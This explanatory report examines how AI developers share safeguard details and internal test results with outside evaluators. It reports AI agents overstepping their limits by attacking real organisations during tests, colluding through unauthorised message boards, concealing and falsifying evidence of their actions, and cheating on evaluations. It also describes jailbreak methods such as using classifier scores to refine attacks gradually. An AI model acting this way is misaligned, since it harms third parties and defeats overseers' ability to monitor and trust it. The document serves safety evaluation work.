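*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes Anthropic's work with both governments' testers on Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several early versions, including ones protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, and Anthropic kept giving them newer versions afterwards. Both had much more access than a customer has.

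Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to the complete set. Testers could build an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it as they added defences. They could also judge a jailbreak's success by comparing the answer it produced with the helpful-only model's answer to the plain question, to see whether the jailbreak had degraded it.

The testers also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, while a customer learns only whether a message got through. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and one attempt scores 0.95 and another 0.55. A customer would see only that both were blocked. A tester who can see the scores knows to drop the first idea and develop the second, and can lower the score gradually over many attempts instead of guessing.

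Anthropic also gave the testers descriptions of how the safeguards fitted together, detailed content rules with specific prohibited requests, and a record of known vulnerabilities. It says this helped teams choose valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". During critical periods, Anthropic and the testers had daily channels of communication.

The government teams found several kinds of weakness. Some attacks planted instructions in the text a classifier was reading, and others disguised harmful requests or answers so that the classifier missed them. Anthropic responded to most of these by patching or retraining its classifiers. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem that a patch couldn't solve, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

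The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by improving it step by step. Such a system needs scores like those Anthropic provided, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this one used them. The two institutes also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored released models and how quickly it could respond to problems.

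Anthropic does not say how many vulnerabilities were found or estimate how hard the classifiers were to beat by the end, so its account is weaker evidence of improvement than OpenAI's. It is better evidence that deep access changes what testers find, because a redesign is a larger response than a patch. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute left the companies to describe the findings, and they were free to choose the ones that reflected well on them.

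### Does this access make attacks too easy?

A criminal can't read the monitor's reasoning or ask OpenAI to turn off its bans. OpenAI makes this point and adds that malicious users would find it much harder to make some of UK AISI's discoveries. If a team with this help needs six hours to find a jailbreak, that time is weak evidence of how long someone without it would take.

The main reply is that testers get this access so they can find flaws quickly, and testing one layer at a time takes far fewer attempts than testing them together. Suppose one attack in five gets past a model's refusal training, one in twenty gets past its classifier, and the two layers fail independently. One attack in a hundred then beats both, so a tester would need about 300 attempts on the full system for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success. Testing the layers separately would take 14 attempts on the model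 and 59 on the classifier for the same chance against each.

Testers can't multiply those separate results to estimate the danger to the public, because the layers may not fail independently. A disguise that gets a request past the classifier may also confuse the model, pushing the combined success rate well below 1 per cent. Or every attack that gets past the classifier may also get past the refusals, making the combined rate 5 per cent. To measure the combined rate, testers have to attack the whole system, preferably from ordinary accounts, with the bans on and the scores hidden. This can also uncover faults in the connections between layers, as the 2025 work on OpenAI's product showed.

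Developers and testers need tests both with and without privileged access, and readers need to know which kind produced a given figure. A jailbreak found with privileged access is a real fault, because someone without that access may stumble on it and security engineers tend to assume that details of a defence will eventually leak. A report should give the hours taken to find it, the access the testers had, and a separate estimate of the hours an attacker without that access would need.

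Tests run under generous conditions can also fail to measure the worst case. UK AISI's Zero Energy network was easier to attack in some respects than a real one, partly because the institute had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. But UK AISI thought the models could have performed better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent, Help Net Security reports. Nobody knows whether, on balance, the test overstated or understated what the models could do against a real network.

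### Frameworks, endpoints and data retention

An evaluator that has only a week with a new model needs to have its software ready beforehand. UK AISI uses Inspect, a framework it released publicly in 2024. Inspect handles work that most tests share, such as holding a conversation over several turns, giving an agent its tools and having another model grade the answers. UK AISI also writes and reviews its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives a model. This saves time and makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis once the results are in.

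The institute has since added more tools. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit sets up isolated environments where an agent can run programs without touching other systems. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts of what agents did, and Transect helps an evaluator follow an agent's work and check an interpretation against the record. Evaluators need such tools because a score alone can mislead. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

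Outside testers mostly have to build their own attackers. OpenAI, for example, doesn't give them access to its own attacker, GPT-Red. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a UK AISI test in which four experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. But outsiders can't check a claim about how well a model resists the developer's own attacker without access to that attacker. As a compromise, a developer could run the attacker on goals the testers choose and give them the transcripts.

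Much privileged access depends on a special endpoint that lets testers choose which safeguards are on and may return classifier scores with each answer. Building one takes engineers' time. OpenAI did custom work for UK AISI, but smaller evaluators may find it harder to get a company to do the same.

Testers also want to keep their questions secret. Prompts stored by a developer may end up in training data and spoil the test for later models. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a set of 600 chemistry questions with the American centre, gave this reason for withholding test data. Government questions may also reveal what a security service knows about a weapon.

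One solution is zero data retention, under which the developer deletes a tester's inputs and outputs after processing them. In 2024, UK AISI asked for something similar, called non-logging guarantees. Zero data retention protects the test but leaves the developer with no record to examine if something goes wrong, a drawback that looked much more serious after the summer of 2026.

### What changed after July 2026

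Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download the tools a human attacker would use, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside their task. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm in the outside world.

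Both conditions were deliberate and had been common practice in the field. UK AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The incident also showed that a test's design can make misbehaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. The mistake explains only part of what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

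General security monitoring caught the problem on 28 July, after some of the damage could already have been done. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them.

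- Internet access now needs a specific justification and comes with detailed controls on what an agent can reach. Until then, UK AISI had used such controls in its other evaluations but not in these.
- Monitoring follows an evaluation while it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Evaluation designs assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and staff check that each task has a solution within the rules.

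On 1 October the AI Security Institute said it had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber authority, and that it could resume most evaluations that week. It called this the first phase of the work. It had also said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that it would search past evaluations for similar behaviour.

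These changes make some measurements harder. An agent with restricted internet access may fail at a task that a criminal's agent could complete, so the test may underestimate the danger. UK AISI can simulate part of the outside world instead. In September it reported on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra that took place entirely in simulations. But an agent may behave differently if it recognises the setting as artificial, and even in July the institute couldn't tell how far the agents had thought they were in a fictional scenario.

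Testing with safeguards off has continued since the incidents. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports on one such test. Controls on the environment around the model, however, have tightened.

Private testing firms have come under pressure to keep better records. Customers of one such firm, Irregular, publicly disclosed incidents that it traced to a single fault in one of its evaluation scenarios. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular fixed the fault and told those affected. Irregular has since described further work on documenting its setups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its test environments. No rule requires every tester to do the same.

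The SC Media commentary argues that customers should demand a "receipt" for every evaluation, so that they can find out months later whether a newly found fault affected their test. It takes the idea from software companies, which record the version and configuration they ran, who approved it and what changed. The case for this is strong. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs to find three cases in which its models had reached real systems, and two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until someone told them. The proposal is harder to carry out under zero data retention, because if the developer deletes the traffic, the tester has to keep and protect a full record. For a small firm, that may be the most demanding part of the job.

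Government advice on test security now includes the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*. Security requirements will probably favour large evaluators, because a university group or a lone researcher can't easily pay for live monitoring.

Access has also come to depend on a tester's country. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. In September, Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to the reports that Kelly relayed about later OpenAI and Anthropic models, the decision came from the White House, which wanted American authorities to test them first. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October, a British minister said that the institute was examining the latest models, including Google's Gemini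 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was confident that the access would continue, but cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

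## What developers tell outside testers about earlier tests

A developer red-teams a model before giving it to outside testers. The developer's records show which methods its staff tried, which ones worked and what was left untested. It can share anything from a one-word answer to the full records.

### From a yes or no to full transcripts

Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer can reveal about its own evaluations into three levels. At the minimal level, the developer only makes assertions about its results, such as yes-or-no answers. At the substantial level, it also explains its methods and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the comprehensive level, it provides full reports and red-team transcripts. The scheme grades information about safeguards, including known weaknesses, separately. It has no specific level for a summary of scores, so the summary's place in the table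 is approximate.

| What the developer shares | Level | What an evaluator can do with it | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no attestation that internal results do not conflict with the evaluator's | Minimal | Rule out a large disagreement | Almost nothing |
| A summary of scores | Minimal to substantial | Compare its own results with the developer's | How capable an unreleased model is |
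| Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Substantial | Judge how far to trust each score | How the developer gets the best performance from a model |
| Known weaknesses and past incidents | Minimal for a list of types, comprehensive for the attack prompts | Start where the system has failed before | Which kinds of attack are worth trying |
| Full internal reports | Comprehensive | Check the thresholds and reasoning behind a conclusion | Gaps in the safeguards and confidential methods |
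| Transcripts of red-team sessions | Comprehensive | Regrade attempts and see what testers left out | Working attacks and dangerous answers |

An attestation is the safest thing for a developer to share, but it may tell the evaluator very little, because a vague result is hard to contradict. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model succeeds at between 20 and 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's figure is 58 per cent. The developer can truthfully say that the results don't conflict, and the evaluator will still think the rate is probably around 40 per cent. If the developer shares its figure, the evaluator can ask what the developer did differently.

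Scores are hard to interpret without sample sizes. If a developer reports that no attack succeeded, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 6 per cent after 50 independent attempts and 0.06 per cent after 5,000. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to know how much of the relevant range of cases a test set covers, since 5,000 attempts in English provide little evidence about requests in other languages.

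Evaluators who have transcripts can dispute the developer's account of a particular attempt. They can also find successes that an automated judge missed, and see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers set the task up badly. Transcripts may show that a model suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring. Apollo Research had this worry about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

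Transcripts would also do the most damage if they leaked. They may contain details about particular pathogens, and a successful attack on one company's model may work on another's, as Gray Swan's replays showed. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting what an evaluator doesn't need, limiting the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements. These measures can't do much about what people remember, so an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

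### What METR asked about GPT-5

METR and OpenAI began experimenting with this kind of sharing in early 2025. In its post on GPT-4.5, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR called oversight based on verifying a developer's internal results "a promising direction" and thanked OpenAI for helping with a prototype.

Later that year, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer for GPT-5. METR explains in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements of what GPT-5 could do and its findings from monitoring the model's reasoning were not misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

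METR needed such answers because each step of its argument depended on something it couldn't observe. It measured the length of the software tasks GPT-5 could complete. The result would be too low if the model had held back, so METR had another AI system read GPT-5's chain of thought for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review found that GPT-5 had cheated on many tasks but suggested it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

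The review could only find what GPT-5 wrote down. If training had rewarded the model for innocent-looking reasoning, or if the model did much of its reasoning in a form that nobody could read, the monitor might have found nothing even in a model that was holding back. An outsider can't settle either point by asking the model more questions, and has to rely on answers from the developer, which knows how it built and trained the model.

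The exact wording of those answers matters, since "we did not train the model on its chain of thought" is a stronger statement than "we did not intend to". Readers of METR's report can't make such distinctions, because the published version omits some details and specific language from the checklist. Lucas Sato of METR listed these among the redactions, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

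METR then used its GPT-5 findings as the starting point for assessing the next model. In November 2025 it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The judgement also assumed that OpenAI had made no changes that mattered for risk to the model's affordances (what it can do in its surroundings), architecture or training incentives. METR could measure task length from outside, but it relied on OpenAI for information about the architecture and training. If one of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 was wrong, the error could pass unnoticed into the later assessment.

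### The gpt-oss review

Reviewers can challenge a developer's methods more easily when they see them than when they get only a yes-or-no answer. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its attempt to retrain the model for dangerous uses. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add protections to an open-weight model or withdraw access after release, so it had to estimate the danger correctly beforehand.

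According to METR (2025), the assessors received an early draft of the paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on the retrained model. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. After receiving the assessors' comments, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the models it was about to release.

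OpenAI required each recommendation to concern further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, to bear on catastrophic risk, and to be feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

Several of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model, which was close to the company's "High" danger threshold, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the only one left, so a fault in it could decide whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. It also added training data closer to the test, made from laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.

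OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted and gave METR reasons for declining the others. METR counts eight as adopted and one more as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI was more willing to improve its existing experiments than to add new ones. By METR's count, it adopted five of the seven recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for further tests.

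METR considered one recommendation only partly addressed, its request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. This was the most important recommendation for interpreting the results. OpenAI first replied that it decided through "a holistic process" that took in test results, safeguards and other factors. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The assessors therefore helped improve the measurement without knowing what result would have made OpenAI reconsider. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing says that the assessors found gaps relevant to the decision and that these "were addressed", which is more generous than METR's account.

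The review still improved the experiments, and METR could name the changes. METR was much less able to check how well OpenAI had carried them out, because it judged the final work from the published paper. METR had also compared what the earlier draft and the published paper said about OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and had METR remove the comparison, so readers can't see how those statements developed.

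### Selected scores and a failed measurement

OpenAI says it gave the organisations that tested GPT-5 "select evaluation results" to make the model's improvements concrete. That wording covers capability scores that OpenAI chose. By default, the company gives testers information it intends to make public, and it provides more when an evaluation requires it. OpenAI does not mention in its account giving testers records of its own attacks on its safeguards, successful or not.

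Even an honest selection of results can mislead outside testers. A company that wants to show how a model has improved will naturally pick tests with clear gains and leave out noisy or contradictory ones. A tester who receives five scores can't tell how typical they are without knowing whether the company ran six tests or 60.

Scores like these became important in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

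- If cheating counted as failure, the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time (95 per cent interval 5 to 40 hours).
- If cheating counted as success, the figure rose above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.
- If METR discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was open about this reasoning, and the conclusion was plausible, but METR had stopped measuring the model independently and was relying partly on OpenAI's numbers.

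OpenAI also shared answers to a questionnaire and reports of internal incidents. In some of the incidents, the model had told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR considered it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, since the same monitoring might catch something worse. That inference holds only if OpenAI noticed most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. METR's June summary does not mention message boards, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had found them by then or had told METR about them.

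### Unredacted reports at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic writes risk reports, each arguing that its models are safe enough with respect to a particular danger. It let METR read the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was given, along with other internal material. METR (2026) published a review of the report in March 2026. The review also covers the redactions, so the public has an outside opinion on passages it can't read.

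This access let METR find problems in another report two months later. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. In an updated review, METR noted that much of the report's other evidence came from internal test suites and monitoring that the public could not see.

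METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. A yes-or-no attestation from Anthropic would have been true, but METR would not have learned from it how weak the supporting argument was.

METR went further inside the company that autumn. From 12 August to 29 October it examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before. The results that Anthropic shared included scores for three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

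Including scores from unreleased models raised the estimate of the acceleration. The document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7 times, while METR put it at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained the difference by saying it had included data from newer models. The intervals are wide enough that the difference may not mean much, but nobody outside the company could have made the higher estimate without those scores.

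The public got much less. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods but less so for safety test results, which would not help a competitor build a stronger model, though they might help a criminal attack an existing one.

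In an earlier exercise, in February and March 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information such as how staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

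### Reading OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, using the company's raw records to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the limits of their evidence.

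OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the agents had attacked anyone else through the same channel.

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They learned during the second visit that OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, which was bound to make attacking look common. After the investigators pointed out that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first set. This time it had searched for any agent that had used the main message board. METR says both return visits substantially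 deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a separate record of the same events in more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check one record against the other, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it.

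OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. This attestation is easier to believe than the answers about GPT-5, because a large deletion would probably have left messages with no apparent author. However, OpenAI supplied both records, which weakens this check. In roughly 7 per cent of transcripts, an agent had also falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but their count would not include any falsification that an agent had hidden perfectly.

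Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credit and raised the rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, whereas other testers describe using shared endpoints. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often failed to highlight what mattered. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The investigators could not question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

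The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. These numbers are well supported because both records provide evidence for them. The investigators also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. That conclusion is less certain because it depends on interpreting long, obscure reasoning, most of which the investigators had not read themselves.

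OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also admits that it considered its future access when making some decisions about drafting and redactions, because it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings.

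On 28 July, the day before it agreed the scope of this investigation with OpenAI, METR called for broader investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

### How the developers compare

The table compares what developers have shared about their own tests and internal incidents. "Silent" means the source named in the row does not mention such sharing.

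| Developer | What it shared | With whom | When | Does the recipient confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Checklist answers and an attestation that results did not conflict | METR | Before GPT-5's release, 2025 | Yes, METR confirms the answers |
| OpenAI | "Select evaluation results" | Outside organisations testing GPT-5 | Before release, 2025 | Silent in METR's progress report |
| OpenAI | Draft paper, training details and test transcripts from o4-mini | METR and other assessors | Before gpt-oss's release, 2025 | Yes, METR |
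| OpenAI | Benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and internal incidents | METR | June 2026 | Yes, METR |
| OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the message board | METR and Redwood Research | After the July 2026 incident | Yes, METR |
| Anthropic | Known weaknesses of its classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after release, 2025 | UK AISI confirms that it received details of the safeguards |
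| Anthropic | Unredacted sabotage report | METR | By March 2026 | Yes, METR |
| Anthropic | Scores for unreleased models, and staff interviews | METR | August to October 2026 | Yes, METR, as Infobae reports |
| Google and Meta | Non-public information, such as internal use of models | METR | February to March 2026 | Yes, METR |
| xAI | Silent on internal results; it supplied access and tokens | METR | No date given | Silent |

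The xAI row comes from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which describes METR's own dealings with developers, so xAI may have shared results with someone else. METR's progress report describes Google's and Meta's contributions together with those of the other two companies, so readers can't tell which company was more open.

METR confirms most of the sharing in the table, so the comparison partly reflects which evaluator publishes most about its working arrangements. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free access and computing credit. A commercial tester may be told just as much about earlier tests but have no reason, or no permission, to say so.

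Most of the material concerns what models can do or how they behave when working alone. For someone trying to break a safeguard, the most useful item is the record of known weaknesses that Anthropic gave the two government institutes. None of the other rows includes a developer's log of its own attempts to jailbreak a model, including the failed ones. The gpt-oss transcripts come closest, but they show what a model could do after OpenAI had trained it for misuse and it no longer refused requests.

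Developers also tended to share their fullest records late. METR reviewed the unredacted Opus 4.6 report after that model's release, and it saw OpenAI's agent transcripts only after the attack. Before the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when outside findings could still have changed the decision to release, METR worked mainly from OpenAI's answers and scores OpenAI selected.

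## How earlier results change what an outside tester may conclude

Suppose an outside team attacks a new model for a week and finds nothing serious. The developer then reveals that its own staff attacked the same model for two months and also found nothing. The outside team now has more reason to think the model is sound, even though it has done no more testing. How much more depends on whether the two teams would miss the same problems.

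### What outsiders can do with the records

Earlier results save testers time. If the developer has tried 200 ways of disguising a dangerous request and the model refused every one, a tester can start with something else. The tester needs the developer's log of failed attacks to do this, including how often the developer tried each one. An attack that works one time in 50 will fail 20 times in a row about two times in three, so 20 failures are a poor reason to abandon it. Reading the log also takes time, which testers on a short schedule may not have.

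The records also show which areas no one has tested. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red-teaming as coverage, a full view of the ways a system could cause harm, though it says the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Free exploration tends to give poor coverage because, according to *STAR* (2024), testers tend towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and their attacks reflect their own experience. Two teams that favour the same weaknesses will leave the same gaps. An outside tester who can see where the developer concentrated its attempts can start elsewhere.

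When an outside tester's scores differ from the developer's, the cause may be a faulty test set-up. Suppose the developer's model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises, but outside testers get it to solve only 20 of the same 100. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. A provider may be serving a compressed version of the model, for example, or the evaluator's software may be formatting prompts incorrectly. The advice is for automated tests of capability, and the paper leaves red-teaming out of its scope. But the same faults can spoil an attack, since a jailbreak may fail only because the faults have left the model unable to give a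 useful answer.

Outside testers may also get a higher score than the developer, which suggests that the developer's staff failed to draw out everything the model can do. UK AISI asked developers for internal results in 2024 partly to use them "for calibration".

Attack success rates are harder to compare than exam scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates measure a system's safety. Because teams may define a successful attack differently, outside testers need the developer's definition before they look for a broken connection.

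### When both teams find nothing

Earlier results can also strengthen the conclusion an outside tester draws when a test finds nothing. In an example with invented numbers, the tester initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a particular serious flaw. The tester then runs a test that would catch the flaw 40 per cent of the time if it were there and never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing.

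If 100 of 200 such models are flawed and the test catches 40 of those, 60 flawed and 100 sound models will have clean results. The chance that a model with a clean result has the flaw is then 60 in 160, or 37.5 per cent.

Now the developer shares a clean result from an internal test that would catch the flaw 60 per cent of the time. If the two tests miss flaws independently, the internal test catches 36 of the remaining 60, leaving 24. The chance of a flaw falls to 24 in 124, or about 19 per cent. The table shows two other possibilities.

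| What the outsider has to go on | Flawed models left, out of 100 | Chance that this model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| A clean outside test | 60 | 37.5% |
| Two clean tests with independent misses | 24 | 19% |
| Two clean tests, with the outsider aiming at the gaps in the internal one and catching 70% of what it missed | 12 | 11% |
| Two clean tests, with the outsider able to find only what the insiders would also have found | 40 | 29% |

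In the last row the outside test adds nothing, because the internal test alone would give 29 per cent. Even if the outsiders worked longer and raised their detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the figure would stay at 29 as long as they found only what the insiders would find. If they could catch a quarter of the flaws that the insiders miss, it would fall to 23 per cent. Having different blind spots from the internal team therefore matters as much as effort, and an outside team that thinks like the internal one makes poor use of a short testing window.

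Real teams fall somewhere between these cases. They recruit from the same small group of specialists, begin with the same public jailbreaks and often use similar models as judges. A case from forensic science shows how the number of people who agree can mislead. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2024 case at a Rhode Island crime laboratory in which three examiners declared a match between items fired from different types of gun. If each examiner had an independent 1 per cent chance of making that mistake, all three would make it in one case in a million. A shared cause is far more likely, and Scurich and Albright blame a failure to understand basic features of the evidence.

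Few outside testers know their own detection rate, let alone the developer's. One way to estimate a detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes for ordinary software. Anthropic tested its auditing agents this way, on models with planted flaws. But *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports an old objection, that planted flaws may be much easier to find than natural ones. Another way is to leave unfixed the real flaws that one team has found, and count how many a second team finds independently.

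### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists use the same idea to count animals they can't see. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go, then later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the frogs. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested using this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many security flaws remain in software. Software engineers had already used it when several people inspected the same design.

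Let the developer's team find a flaws and the outside team b, with m in common, and let N be the unknown total. If the teams work independently, the outsiders should find the same share of the developer's flaws as of all flaws:

m / a = b / N, and therefore N = ab / m

If the developer's team finds 20 flaws and the outsiders find 15, including 6 of the same ones, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams have found 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain. For small samples Geer recommends a corrected formula, (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, where a and b are the number of flaws each team found and m is the number both found. It gives a total of 47, which leaves 18.

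The overlap also provides estimates of the detection rates, which were invented in the earlier example. The outsiders found 6 of the developer's 20 flaws, or 30 per cent, and the developer found 6 of the outsiders' 15, or 40 per cent. These estimates are rough because chance has a large effect on a small overlap. With 4 flaws in common instead of 6, the simple formula would give a total of 75, and with 8 it would give about 38.

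The method depends on several assumptions:

- Neither team knows what the other has found.
- The system stays the same while both teams test it.
- Every flaw is equally easy for a given team to find.
- Someone can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.

The overlap is informative only if the outsiders search before they see the developer's list of flaws, as they do in the blind phase. Suppose they instead begin by reading the list, which has 20 flaws. If they confirm all 20 and find 5 more, the formula gives 20 × 25 / 20 = 25, the number already found, which suggests that none remain. If they avoid everything on the list, m is zero and the formula gives no answer, even though the system contains the same flaws.

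Developers often break the second assumption by fixing flaws as soon as they learn of them. Geer describes a variant in which the hunters keep the frogs they catch and hunt again for the same length of time. They can then estimate the original number of frogs from the drop in the catch. If one round of testing finds 20 flaws and an equal effort after fixes finds 15 more, each round is finding about a quarter of the flaws present, and the original total was about 80. This works only if both rounds are equally skilled and the fixes create no new flaws, conditions that are hard to meet with two different teams.

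Flaws also vary greatly in how hard they are to find, which makes the estimate too low. If a system has 20 easy flaws and 30 hard ones, and two teams each find 60 per cent of the easy flaws and 10 per cent of the hard ones, each team will find about 15 flaws. They will share about 7.5, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 15 × 15 / 7.5 = 30, but the true total is 50. The teams would conclude that 7 or 8 flaws remained when there were 27 or 28.

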